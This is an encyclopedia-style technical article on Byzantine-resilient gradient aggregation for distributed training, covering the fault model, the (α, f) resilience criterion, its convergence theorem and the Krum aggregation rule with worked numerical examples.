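# Byzantine-resilient gradient aggregation: the (α, f) criterion and its limits for very large models

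## Distributed training and the faulty worker

Byzantine-resilient gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many machines when some may return wrong results. In ordinary distributed training, each machine proposes a correction to the model, and the system applies the average of the proposals. Every proposal affects the average, so one machine with a broken processor, or one under an attacker's control, can corrupt the whole model. Byzantine-resilient methods replace the average with a function that limits how far a minority of machines can move the result. The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 distributed computing paper, "The Byzantine Generals Problem" by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which used it for components that may fail in any way.

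### Loss, gradient and the noisy step

A neural network is a function with d adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training needs a measure of how badly the current parameters w perform on an example x, and the loss ℓ(w; x) supplies it: a large value for a bad prediction, a small one for a good prediction. With N training examples, the aim is to make the average loss small:

Q(w) = (1/N) · [ℓ(w; x₁) + … + ℓ(w; x_N)]

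The gradient of Q is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Moving each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry lowers the loss. If a parameter's entry is 2 and the step size (the learning rate, γ) is 0.01, the parameter decreases by 0.02.

Computing the exact gradient takes a pass over all N examples for a single step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random handful instead, a mini-batch S, and updates the parameters with the average gradient over that handful:

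w_new = w − γ · (1/|S|) · [sum of the gradients of ℓ(w; x) over the examples x in S]

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) illustrates the appeal of stochastic gradient steps with a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. An exact gradient step on this set takes ten times as much computation as on the smaller one and yields the same information, while a stochastic step takes the same computation on either set. Large real data sets are less repetitive than this, but they still contain a good deal of near-repetition.

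Gradients computed from mini-batches are noisy. A single stochastic step may point uphill, but the method works because the steps point downhill in expectation. Two honest machines with different mini-batches will send different gradients, so a vector that deviates from the others is not proof that its sender is faulty.

### One round with a parameter server

SGD splits easily across machines. A worker, here and throughout, is one participant that computes a gradient on its own batch of data. In the arrangement that Li, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server*, proposed, worker machines hold the data and do the heavy computation, while server machines maintain the shared parameters. *Garfield* (2020), a paper on software for Byzantine-resilient training, describes the usual round:

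1. The server broadcasts the current parameters to all workers.
2. Each worker computes a gradient on its own mini-batch.
3. Each worker sends its gradient to the server.
4. The server combines the gradients, typically by averaging them.
5. The server updates the parameters with the result, and the next round begins.

Many systems have no server and instead use all-reduce, an operation in which the machines sum their gradients and all receive the total, so the arithmetic is the same. With k processors, practitioners usually make the total batch k times larger, so that each processor does as much work as it would alone, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. This makes each step more accurate, because averaging independent gradient estimates divides the typical error by the square root of their number. Sixteen workers, for example, cut it to a quarter. If no worker misbehaves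 and all of them stay synchronized, averaging is provably the optimal way to combine the gradients, according to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019). Any replacement therefore performs worse in some respect when there are no faults.

In this picture, each worker has a complete copy of the model. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split each copy across a group of chips and run several groups in parallel on different data. Each group then counts as one worker, and a fault in any of its chips can corrupt the single gradient it produces.

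### The Byzantine threat model

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), presented at NIPS the same year under the title *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, sets out the fault model from which most later work starts. Of n workers, up to f are Byzantine. In every round, each honest worker sends a vector Vᵢ whose expected value is the true gradient, and the honest vectors are drawn independently from the same distribution. A Byzantine worker can send any vector. The server does not know which workers are honest. It applies a fixed function F, the aggregation rule, to the n vectors and uses the output F(V₁, …, Vₙ) in place of the gradient.

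The model assumes that Byzantine workers know the whole system, including the rule F and the vectors that the honest workers propose in the same round, and that they can coordinate. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) also assumes that they have unlimited computing power and access to the entire data set. Real attackers will rarely have all of this, but a guarantee against such an opponent also covers every weaker one, including a machine that sends garbage because of a bad memory chip.

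Two other assumptions favour the defence. The first is that the server is reliable. Blanchard and colleagues remark in a footnote that standard replication techniques could remove this single point of failure. In *Genuinely distributed Byzantine machine learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues observe that the earlier defences all depend on a trusted server, and they study training without one. The second assumption is that the rounds are synchronous. If a worker's vector fails to arrive, the server counts it as zero and carries on, so an attacker gains no more by staying silent than by sending a zero vector.

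There is also an upper limit on f. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) state in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that n must exceed 2f for any rule whose error stays in proportion to the spread of the honest vectors. Intuitively, if half of the workers are Byzantine, they can agree on a false gradient and scatter their vectors around it just as honest workers scatter theirs around the true one. The server then receives two equally large and equally plausible groups of vectors.

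### Why repeating every computation is too expensive

State-machine replication was a standard remedy for such faults in distributed computing long before anyone applied it to SGD. Several machines execute the same operations, and the system accepts a result that enough of them agree on. Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways to apply this to training and rejected both. In the first, all machines agree on a sample of data and each computes the update from it, but then every machine does all the work, which removes the benefit of having many. In the second, the machines agree only on which proposed update to apply, but then they cannot check that its sender computed it from real data.

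Replication is more feasible when only some workers repeat each other's work. In *DRACO*, Chen and colleagues showed that the workers must compute each gradient at least 2f + 1 times if the server is to recover the exact sum of the gradients whatever f Byzantine workers send. In a majority vote, for example, f colluding workers can all return the same wrong vector, and the server needs f + 1 correct copies to outvote them. One of the paper's schemes uses such a vote. It divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives every member of a group the same examples, and the server takes the majority answer from each group.

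With *DRACO*, the trained model is identical to the one a fault-free run would have produced, so every convergence proof for ordinary SGD still applies. In 2018 experiments on Amazon's cloud with image classifiers such as ResNet-152, *DRACO* was also several times to orders of magnitude faster than aggregation by the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors), which is slow to compute.

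The computation needed for replication grows with f. Protecting against one Byzantine worker triples it, and protecting against ten in a hundred requires 21 copies of each gradient. A hundred workers then do the useful work of fewer than five. An operator might accept this overhead for one or two suspected machines, at least for a while. But when the suspected machines are a fixed fraction of a large system, replication uses up nearly all the computing capacity that the extra machines add. Research therefore turned to the aggregation rule, where each worker computes its gradient once and the server uses only the gradients it receives.

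### One bad worker defeats every weighted average

The obvious rules to try are the average and its relatives, in which the server multiplies each vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ, with every λᵢ different from zero

Blanchard and colleagues proved that no rule of this form survives a single Byzantine worker. Suppose that worker n is Byzantine and that its controller would like the output to be some vector U, any vector at all. The worker sends

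Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁V₁ − λ₂V₂ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)

When the server multiplies the attacker's vector by λₙ, the factor 1/λₙ disappears. The subtracted terms then cancel the honest workers' contributions, leaving U. For the plain average, every weight is 1/n, so the attacker's vector is n·U minus the sum of the honest vectors.

Suppose four workers train a model with one parameter, the server averages their gradients, and an attacker controls one worker. The three honest workers send 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0, which average to 2.0. The attacker wants the server to use −2.0, so that the parameter moves uphill by as much as it should have moved downhill. The honest gradients sum to 6, so the attacker sends 4 × (−2) − 6 = −14. The server then computes (2.2 + 1.8 + 2.0 − 14)/4 = −2.0.

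Giving the suspected worker a smaller weight does not help. With weights of 0.3 for each of the three honest workers and 0.1 for the fourth, the honest part of the sum is 1.8, and the attacker can still make the total −2.0 by sending −38. Only a weight of exactly zero removes the worker's influence, and the server can't assign it without already knowing which worker is Byzantine. The same calculation applies to each coordinate of a gradient of any dimension.

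A faulty worker must know the honest vectors to set the average to an exact value, but it can ruin the average without knowing them, because nothing limits the size of the vector it sends. If a hardware fault turns the fourth number into 1,000,000, the average is about 250,000, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the parameter jumps by 2,500 in a single step. A faulty worker that sends vectors of ordinary size does little harm when the average covers many workers. Among a hundred workers whose true gradient is 2, one that sends −2 lowers the average from 2 to 1.96.

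A value of −14 stands out among three numbers close to 2, and better rules can make use of this. The median of the four numbers (halfway between the middle two) is 1.9, and it stays between 1.8 and 2.2 whatever the fourth number is. A rule that treats each vector according to its position among the others is not linear, so the impossibility result does not apply to it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this protection is much harder to achieve for vectors than for single numbers, and most of the theory deals with that difficulty.

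### Two settings

Faulty workers occur in two different situations, and much of the disagreement about how useful these methods are arises because people have different situations in mind.

In the first setting, a single owner runs all the machines in a cluster. Failures are accidents, such as software bugs, stalled processes and silent hardware errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. The owner can inspect a machine, repeat a step or take a worker out of service. The owner also controls the data and can shuffle it so that every worker draws from the same pool. Most early work on Byzantine resilience assumes identically distributed data, which *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) calls a strong assumption but a justifiable one in a centralised setting.

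The second is open participation, where volunteers lend their computers to a shared run, or hospitals train a model together without sharing their records. Some workers may be hostile, and one person may control several, so collusion is a realistic worry. The organiser cannot inspect the machines. The data never leaves its owner, so nobody can shuffle it across workers, and honest workers may send systematically different gradients as a result.

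The 2017 model takes its omniscient, coordinated attacker from open participation and its honest workers, whose gradients are identically distributed, from the private cluster. An engineer with a private cluster can fairly object that the attacker is exaggerated, while someone who runs an open project can object that the honest workers are too much alike. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in local data sets among the causes of Byzantine failure. On that reading, a hospital with unusual patients counts as a fault, although its data may be just what the model being trained lacks.

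Doubts of the first kind are as old as the method. In a review published by NIPS, a machine-learning researcher voted against *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). In the experiments, the paper's rule, Krum, performed far worse than plain averaging when all workers were honest, and by the reviewer's reading it became useful only once a third of them were Byzantine. The reviewer thought such a failure rate extremely high and asked for a single application that needed the protection. That was a reasonable request for a 2017 cluster, but the failure rate alone does not determine whether protection is needed, because one worker in a thousand can ruin an average if its vector is large enough. The cluster's owner may, however, have simpler ways to catch such a vector than a rule designed to withstand colluding workers. The reviewer's argument is much weaker for an open run, where the organiser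 cannot control how many participants are hostile.

Corrupt data can affect both open runs and clusters. The survey *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023) classifies both misbehaving machines and nodes with corrupt data as Byzantine, and Bareilles and colleagues likewise treat poisoned training examples as another way to produce a malicious gradient. In an open run, the corrupt examples stay with the participant who supplied them, so an aggregation rule has a chance of limiting their effect. In a cluster, shuffling spreads them across all the workers, so every gradient is slightly wrong in the same direction and the server has no honest majority to rely on.

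## What the (α, f) criterion requires

No rule can recover the exact gradient from noisy vectors when some of them are false, so any standard for such rules must allow some error. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a standard that allows considerable error, called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. On average, the output must have a guaranteed component along the true gradient, and its size must be limited. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) still describes this as the most widely used definition.

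### The definition

Here ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v, and ⟨u, v⟩ is the inner product of vectors u and v, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inner product also equals ‖u‖ ‖v‖ times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it is positive when that angle is below 90°.

Fix an angle α, at least 0° and less than 90°, and a number f of Byzantine workers. The honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution G, whose mean is the true gradient g. Byzantine vectors B₁, …, B_f take any f of the n places, and they may depend on the honest vectors in any way. Let F be the rule's output. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if, whatever the Byzantine vectors are and whichever places they take,

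(i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0, and

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖^r is at most a linear combination of terms E‖G‖^(r₁) · … · E‖G‖^(rₙ₋₁), where r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ = r.

E is an average over the honest workers' random choice of data, not over possible attacks. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) stress in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that the two conditions must hold for the worst attack. The definition has a single g because it assumes that all honest vectors have the same distribution.

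A small step against F, with learning rate γ, changes the loss by about −γ⟨F, g⟩, so condition (i) guarantees an expected decrease of at least about γ(1 − sin α)‖g‖². The exact gradient would give a decrease of about γ‖g‖², so attackers can reduce the expected decrease by at most a fraction sin α. For example, with a gradient of length 2, a learning rate of 0.01 and α = 30°, the expected decrease is at least about 0.02, compared with 0.04 for the exact gradient.

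Condition (ii) limits the size of the steps. Suppose a rule's output were the true gradient plus an error of length one million, with a coin toss choosing between two opposite directions for the error. The errors cancel on average, so condition (i) holds, yet every step would wreck the model. Condition (ii) excludes this by limiting the moments of the output (the averages of the second, third and fourth powers of its length) in terms of those of an honest gradient. However, it doesn't specify the coefficients in the linear combination, so it keeps the output's size finite but not necessarily small.

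Resilience in this sense depends on the gradients as well as the rule. Blanchard and colleagues proved it for their rule, Krum, only for cases where the true gradient is long enough compared with the noise. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) describes this kind of comparison as the only theoretical test available. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule that fails it may still be resilient.

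### A ball, a cone and a half-space

The name α comes from a picture. Draw g as an arrow from the origin, and put a ball of radius r = ‖g‖ sin α around its tip. If the expected output lies anywhere in this ball, condition (i) holds, because

⟨E F, g⟩ = ‖g‖² + ⟨E F − g, g⟩ ≥ ‖g‖² − r‖g‖ = (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖².

The inequality uses the fact that the inner product of two vectors is never less than minus the product of their lengths. A line from the origin tangent to the ball around g meets the radius at a right angle, so the sine of the line's angle with g is r/‖g‖ = sin α. The ball therefore fits exactly inside a cone from the origin with half-angle α around g, and an expected output inside the ball points within α of the true gradient.

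If g = (10, 0) and α = 30°, the ball around g has radius 5. The line from the origin at 30° to g is tangent to the ball at about (7.5, 4.3). The point of the ball nearest the origin is (5, 0), and its inner product with g is 50, the minimum that condition (i) allows.

Condition (i) alone is much weaker than requiring the expected output to lie in the ball. In this example, it only requires the first entry of the expected output to be at least 5, and the second entry can be anything. The vector (5, 50) satisfies the condition because its inner product with g is 50, even though it points 84° away from g. The vectors that satisfy condition (i) fill a half-space, and the ball is a small part of it. The vector (4, 0) points in the same direction as g but fails the condition because it is too short.

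In the definition, α sets a minimum for the expected output's component along g but does not limit the angle between them. Summaries often state this imprecisely. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience*, for example, says the definition means that the expected output should deviate by no more than α from the true gradient.

Condition (ii) narrows the angle somewhat. If it gives E‖F‖² ≤ C · E‖G‖² for some constant C, then the cosine of the angle between E F and g is at least

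(1 − sin α) · ‖g‖ / √(C · (‖g‖² + s²)),

where s is the gradient noise, the root-mean-square distance between an honest gradient and g. This number is positive, so the angle stays below 90°. How far below depends on C and on the noise as well as on α. For Krum the cone is nevertheless the right picture, since the proof of its resilience places the expected output inside the ball.

Other researchers have proposed looser and stricter versions of the criterion. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) objected to guarantees that only bound the distance between the output and the true gradient g. Since g approaches zero near a stationary point, a vector within a fixed distance of it can point backwards. They proposed requiring ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ 0 instead. This is weaker than condition (i), which implies it. A rule that always returned the zero vector would satisfy their requirement, although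 the model would never learn anything.

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) makes the attacker stronger by letting the false numbers belong to different workers in different coordinates, as might happen if errors struck individual numbers at random. In the 2017 definition, they all belong to the same f workers. No rule that returns one of the received vectors unchanged, as Krum does, is safe under the generalised version, because every vector may contain a false entry even if few entries are false in any one coordinate.

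### The convergence theorem

The two conditions are designed to fit an existing proof. In Bottou's *Online Learning and Stochastic Approximations*, a text from 1998, the convergence proof for SGD without faulty workers needs a step that goes downhill on average and has bounded moments. Blanchard and colleagues replaced the honest gradient in that proof with Krum's output. Training follows w_{t+1} = w_t − γ_t F_t, where F_t is the output in round t, and their theorem has five assumptions:

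1. The loss Q is never negative and has three continuous derivatives.
2. The learning rates γ_t add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is an example.
3. An honest gradient G equals the true gradient on average, and for r = 2, 3 and 4 its moments satisfy E‖G‖^r ≤ A_r + B_r‖w‖^r for some constants A_r and B_r.
4. At every w, η · s(w) ≤ ‖∇Q(w)‖ · sin α, for one fixed α below 90°. Here ∇Q(w) is the true gradient at w, s(w) is the gradient noise there, and η is a number set by n, f and the rule.
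5. Beyond some distance from the origin, where ‖w‖² ≥ D, the gradient's length is at least some ε > 0, and its angle with w is at most β, where α + β < 90°.

The conclusion is that, with probability one, ∇Q(w_t) converges to zero.

Decreasing learning rates are standard in this kind of proof. Their infinite sum lets the parameters travel any distance, and their finite sum of squares damps the noise. The assumption about distant parameters keeps the parameters from drifting outwards indefinitely across a plateau. Bottou notes that neural networks do not always satisfy his version of this assumption, because the S-shaped functions that networks then used flatten out for large inputs, but that well-known tricks fix this. *A simplified convergence theory for Byzantine resilient stochastic gradient descent* (2022) drops the requirement that α + β < 90°.

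Each of the proof's three steps uses the quasi-martingale convergence theorem. The theorem guarantees that a nonnegative random quantity converges with probability one if its expected increases have a finite sum.

The first step is to show that the parameters stay bounded. Let u be zero when ‖w‖² is below D and (‖w‖² − D)² otherwise. Each training step changes u by a term proportional to γ_t, plus terms of order γ_t² or smaller. Because u contains the fourth power of ‖w‖, these smaller terms contain up to the fourth power of ‖F‖, which is why condition (ii) extends to the fourth moment. When ‖w‖² exceeds D, the gradient lies within an angle β of w, and the expected output lies within an angle α of the gradient. The expected output is therefore less than 90° from w, and subtracting it moves w inwards. Only the terms in γ_t² can make u grow on average, and their sum is finite, so u converges.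 If its limit were above zero, ‖w‖² would stay above D and the inward changes, each proportional to γ_t, would add up to infinity, which contradicts the convergence of u. Hence u tends to zero and the parameters stay bounded.

This argument uses the cone, which condition (i) does not supply. Take g = (10, 0) and the output (5, 50) again, with w = (100, −100). The gradient is 45° from w and α is 30°, so their sum is 75°, which satisfies the theorem's requirement. But ⟨w, F⟩ = 500 − 5,000, which is negative, so subtracting the output moves w farther from the origin. The analysis by Blanchard and colleagues therefore relies on the ball as well as on Krum's being (α, f)-resilient, although they write that it relies only on the latter. This does not harm the result for Krum, but *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* reuses the theorem for any rule that meets the definition. A rule checked only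 against conditions (i) and (ii) would need a separate argument that the parameters stay bounded.

Next comes the loss. On a bounded region the curvature of Q is bounded too, so for some constant K the expected change in the loss in one step is at most

−γ_t(1 − sin α)‖∇Q(w_t)‖² + Kγ_t².

Individual steps may raise the loss, but the expected increases have a finite sum, and the loss converges. Its total decrease cannot exceed its starting value plus those increases, so the sum of γ_t‖∇Q(w_t)‖² over all steps must also be finite.

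Because the learning rates add up to infinity, the sum of γ_t‖∇Q(w_t)‖² can be finite only if the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. To rule out that it grows back in between, the proof applies the convergence theorem to ‖∇Q(w_t)‖². The expected increases of this quantity are at most a constant times γ_t‖∇Q(w_t)‖² plus a constant times γ_t², and both terms have finite sums. (The ball is needed here too, to keep the expected output from being much longer than the gradient.) The squared length therefore converges, and its limit must be zero.

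### Noise that must vanish

Blanchard and colleagues say that their first four assumptions are those of Bottou's proof. Bottou's list, as revised in 2012, has only four entries: smoothness, learning rates, moments, and the behaviour of distant parameters. None of these compares noise with gradient length. The noise condition, which does, is new in the Byzantine theorem and is by far the most demanding of its five assumptions.

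At a stationary point ‖∇Q‖ is zero, so the condition forces s to be zero as well. Every honest worker would then have to compute a gradient of exactly zero, whatever mini-batch it drew. The loss has at least one stationary point, because it rises in the outward direction beyond the distance D and so has a minimum within that distance. Together, the five assumptions therefore require the noise to vanish at one or more points.

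Bottou observes that the variance of the updates generally stays positive even at the solution. Xie and colleagues objected to Krum's proof on these grounds, arguing that if any noise remains, the condition must fail as training approaches a critical point, and that it is less likely to hold the better SGD converges. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, call the assumption that this noise disappears "vanishing variance" and list it among several assumptions in the field that often fail in practice. The natural exception is a model that fits every training example perfectly, because each example's gradient is then zero at the solution. Even then, the noise would have to shrink at least as fast as the gradient as training approaches the solution.

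A model with one parameter shows how the condition fails. Let the loss on an example x be ½(w − x)², and let half of the examples be 4 and half be 6. The true gradient is w − 5. A worker that draws a single example computes w − 4 or w − 6, so the noise has standard deviation 1 at every w. For a rule with η = 10, the condition fails whenever w is within 10 of the solution, w = 5. At the solution, honest workers send +1 or −1 with equal probability. A few Byzantine workers can bias the result by all sending +1, because honest workers send that value too.

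The example also shows that the condition can be stricter than necessary. At w = 12, honest workers send 8 or 6. Both values are positive, so the median would move the parameter the right way as long as most workers are honest. The true gradient there is 7, below the threshold of 10, so the theorem gives no guarantee, but this does not mean that an attacker can succeed.

Blanchard and colleagues (2017) point out that Byzantine workers can exploit the noise wherever the gradient is shorter than η · s. They therefore interpret the theorem to mean that the parameters almost surely reach a basin around points where ‖∇Q‖ ≤ η · s, a region where the landscape is "almost flat".

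This reading is more believable than the theorem's literal conclusion, but it is also weaker, and the proof does not quite establish it. As long as the noise condition holds with some margin, the loss falls on average, and because the learning rates sum to infinity, the parameters cannot stay outside the basin forever. But the proof does not rule out attackers driving the loss up again once the parameters are inside, so it supports the claim that training keeps returning to the basin but not that it settles there.

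What counts as "almost flat" also depends on the noise. In the one-parameter example, the basin extends from −5 to 15, and at its edges the gradient is ten times as large as the noise. Larger mini-batches shrink the basin by reducing the noise. Averaging over 100 examples divides the noise by 10, so the basin then extends only from 4 to 6.

### What the criterion leaves open

Even if the noise condition held everywhere, so that the gradient tended to zero, training could still end at a poor minimum, a saddle point (where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others) or a plateau. Bottou's theorem for fault-free SGD has the same limitation. He points out that noise usually shakes the parameters off a saddle point, though one can construct exceptions. With Byzantine workers, an attacker controls part of the noise, so there is less reason to expect the parameters to escape. El Mhamdi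 and colleagues showed that an attacker can make training converge to a useless model without contradicting the proof.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate. It describes only the limit of infinitely many steps, so a run of any fixed length could end far from that limit. Condition (i) does bound the expected progress of each step from below, but the bound is close to zero when α is close to 90°. Farhadkhani and colleagues later proved an explicit rate for a different procedure, in which workers send running averages of their gradients and the aggregation rule has to meet a different criterion. Assuming only a smooth loss and unbiased gradients with bounded variance, they showed that the expected squared length of the gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

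Finally, the definition concerns the average outcome of a single round. In any particular round the update may go uphill, and condition (ii) limits the output's size only on average. Some later criteria, such as the (f, κ)-robustness of *Fixing by Mixing*, bound the output's error for every set of received vectors, without averaging. But bounding each round separately does not prevent small errors from adding up. Condition (i) sets a minimum only for the component along g, so attackers can push the output in the same direction perpendicular to g every round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that if a training method ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds, there are problems on which an error remains however long training continues. Their result assumes noise that never vanishes, so it does not contradict the 2017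 theorem.

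## Krum and the other aggregation rules

Blanchard and colleagues named their rule, Krum, after a medieval Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. Krum picks one of the n received vectors that has many others nearby. The most obvious way to choose such a vector fails if two attackers work together.

### Two colluders can capture the centre

One could return the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Let M be the average of the n received vectors. For any vector U,

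‖U − V₁‖² + … + ‖U − Vₙ‖² = n‖U − M‖² + C,

where C does not depend on U. The rule therefore returns whichever received vector is closest to M, and a single Byzantine worker can put M anywhere. A lone attacker gains little from this, because the vector that drags the average away ends up farther from it than the honest vectors are. With two attackers, one can drag the average and the other can send a vector equal to it.

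Suppose seven workers train a model with one parameter. Workers 1 to 5 are honest and send 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2, which average to 1.0. Workers 6 and 7 are Byzantine and want the server to use −1. Worker 6 sends −1 and worker 7 sends −11. The seven numbers add up to −7, so their average is −1. This is the value worker 6 sent, and the rule returns it. The attackers can make the rule return any other value B by sending B and 6B − 5.

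### The algorithm

Blanchard and colleagues removed this weakness by judging each vector only by its nearest neighbours. A vector sent from far away then has no effect on the scores of the honest ones. Krum works as follows:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of received vectors.
2. For each vector, find the n − f − 2 other vectors closest to it.
3. Add up the squared distances to these neighbours. The sum is the vector's score.
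4. Return the vector with the lowest score. If several vectors tie, return the one from the worker with the lowest number.

The proof of Krum's resilience requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so tolerating two Byzantine workers takes at least seven workers. Krum's running time is of order n²(d + log n), or roughly n²d for a large model, because there are about n²/2 pairs of gradients and each distance involves all d coordinates. Averaging takes time of order nd.

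In the example, n − f − 2 is 3. Against the attack with −1 and −11, the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 each have the score 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. Worker 6 has the score 10.85, because its three nearest neighbours are honest values about 2 away. Krum breaks the tie in favour of worker 1 and returns its value, 1.0.

If both attackers send 10 instead, the average of the seven numbers rises to 3.57. The attackers' values are at distance zero from each other, but each one's score also includes its next two nearest neighbours, the honest values 1.2 and 1.1. Each attacker therefore scores about 157, and Krum again returns 1.0.

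A less conspicuous attack is more effective. If both attackers send 1.2, three workers share that value, and each has a score of only 0.01. Krum returns 1.2, at the edge of the honest range, while the plain average would have been 1.06. The attackers can even push the output slightly beyond the honest range. If they send 1.25 and 1.36, Krum returns 1.25, because its score of 0.0371 is slightly lower than the 0.0381 of the honest 1.2. Krum can therefore return a Byzantine vector, so a proof of its safety has to show that any Byzantine vector it returns is close to honest ones.

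### Why a Byzantine winner must be near honest vectors

Blanchard and colleagues aimed to show that Krum's expected output lies within η·s of the true gradient g, where s is the gradient noise and η depends only on n and f. If η·s is less than ‖g‖, condition (i) holds with sin α = η·s/‖g‖. To do this, they compared the vector Krum selects with the average of its honest neighbours, treating the cases of an honest and a Byzantine selected vector separately.

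Suppose Krum selects an honest vector. The expected squared distance between two independent honest vectors is 2s², because each contributes s². An honest vector's honest neighbours are the honest vectors closest to it, so their mean squared distance from it is at most 2s² in expectation. The squared distance to the average of several points is at most the average of the squared distances to them, so the expected squared distance from an honest vector to the average of its honest neighbours is also at most 2s². Krum could select any of the n − f honest vectors, so the proof adds up their bounds, giving (n − f) · 2s².

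Now suppose Krum selects a Byzantine vector B. Its score is no higher than that of any honest vector V. Since every term in a score is at least zero, the squared distances from B to its honest neighbours add up to no more than V's score. So B can be far from the honest vectors only if V's score is large, and the attackers can't make it large. Of the n − 1 other vectors, n − f − 2 count as V's neighbours and f + 1 do not. At most f of those f + 1 are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. Every Byzantine neighbour of V is at least as close to V as that honest vector is.

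The rest is counting. The squared distance from V to the outsider is at most the sum of the squared distances from V to all the other honest vectors, and this sum is (n − f − 1) · 2s² on average. V has at most n − f − 2 honest neighbours and at most f Byzantine ones, so its expected score is at most

[(n − f − 2) + f(n − f − 1)] · 2s².

B has at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours. Dividing by this number bounds the squared distance from B to their average. (If n did not exceed 2f + 2, the number could be zero, and the proof would fail.) Any of the f Byzantine workers might win, so the proof multiplies the result by f. Adding the part for honest winners gives

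η² = 2 · [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

Condition (ii) follows from the same inequalities. A selected Byzantine vector is close to an average of honest vectors, so its length is at most a constant times the sum of the honest lengths, which bounds the moments of the output.

### How large η is, and how large it needs to be

For seven workers with two Byzantine, η² = 2 · (5 + 22) = 54. It is about 36 for eleven workers with two Byzantine, and about 334 for 39 workers with nine Byzantine. The true gradient must be at least 7.3, 6.0 and 18.3 times as long, respectively, as the noise in a single worker's gradient, which in practice requires very large batches. Adding honest workers while f stays fixed lowers η at first, but η eventually grows like √n. If f is a fixed fraction of the workers, η eventually grows like n.

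The formula also gives η² = 2n when f = 0 (no attackers). Krum then returns one honest gradient out of n. If the noise is symmetric around g, the expected output is exactly g, yet the theorem's bound on its squared error is 2n·s². The bound is loose partly because the proof adds a term for every worker that might be selected, although only one is, and partly because it replaces one distance to an outsider with a sum over all honest workers.

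The proof also has a gap, because it treats the average of the winner's honest neighbours as if its expected value were g. Each honest vector equals g on average, but Krum selects the winner and its neighbours by their values. When the attackers send 1.2 in the seven-worker example, the winner's only honest neighbour is 1.1. If attackers copy the highest honest value in every round, the honest neighbours will keep coming from the upper end of the honest values, so their average will be above g.

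Later work avoids the problem by comparing the output with the mean of all the honest vectors. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any n − f of them, the squared distance from the output to the mean of those n − f is at most κ times their average squared distance from that mean. The honest workers' vectors are one such group, and membership in it doesn't depend on what the workers send, so the expected value of their mean is g. The rule's expected output is therefore within √κ·s of g, and κ can replace η² in the noise condition.

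Bareilles and colleagues (2026) proved that κ = (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f), about 5.83 · (n − f)/(n − 2f), is enough for a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour than the original. *Fixing by Mixing* had earlier reached the same expression with 6 in place of 5.83. In the three examples, κ is 9.7, 7.5 and 8.3, much smaller than the η² values of 54, 36 and 334. For 39 workers, the gradient has to be only 2.9 times as long as the noise. Blanchard and colleagues had asked whether η had to grow in proportion to n. For this version, that growth is avoidable because κ depends only on the fraction of Byzantine workers. κ is always below η² when n exceeds 2f + 2, so the 2017 claim about condition (i) holds for this version despite the gap in the 2017 proof.

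However, Krum's error can't be made arbitrarily small. In an example that Bareilles and colleagues used for their lower bound, applied here to 39 workers, nineteen honest workers send 1, while eleven honest workers and nine attackers send 0. The honest mean is 0.63, but zeros outnumber ones twenty to nineteen, so Krum returns 0. The squared error is 1.7 times the honest workers' average squared distance from their mean. The smallest valid κ for Krum with 39 workers and nine attackers therefore lies between 1.7 and 8.3.

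### Multi-Krum and the cost of discarding gradients

Krum discards n − 1 gradients in every round, so it loses the noise reduction that averaging provides. With Krum, a cluster of 39 workers takes steps about as noisy as those of one machine, even if no worker is faulty.

Multi-Krum returns the average of m vectors instead of a single vector. Blanchard and colleagues described two ways to choose them. One is to run Krum repeatedly, removing the selected vector each time, until m have been selected, which multiplies the computation by m. The other is to compute the scores once and take the m lowest-scoring vectors. They left the resilience of this faster method as an open question, but later papers usually mean this method by Multi-Krum.

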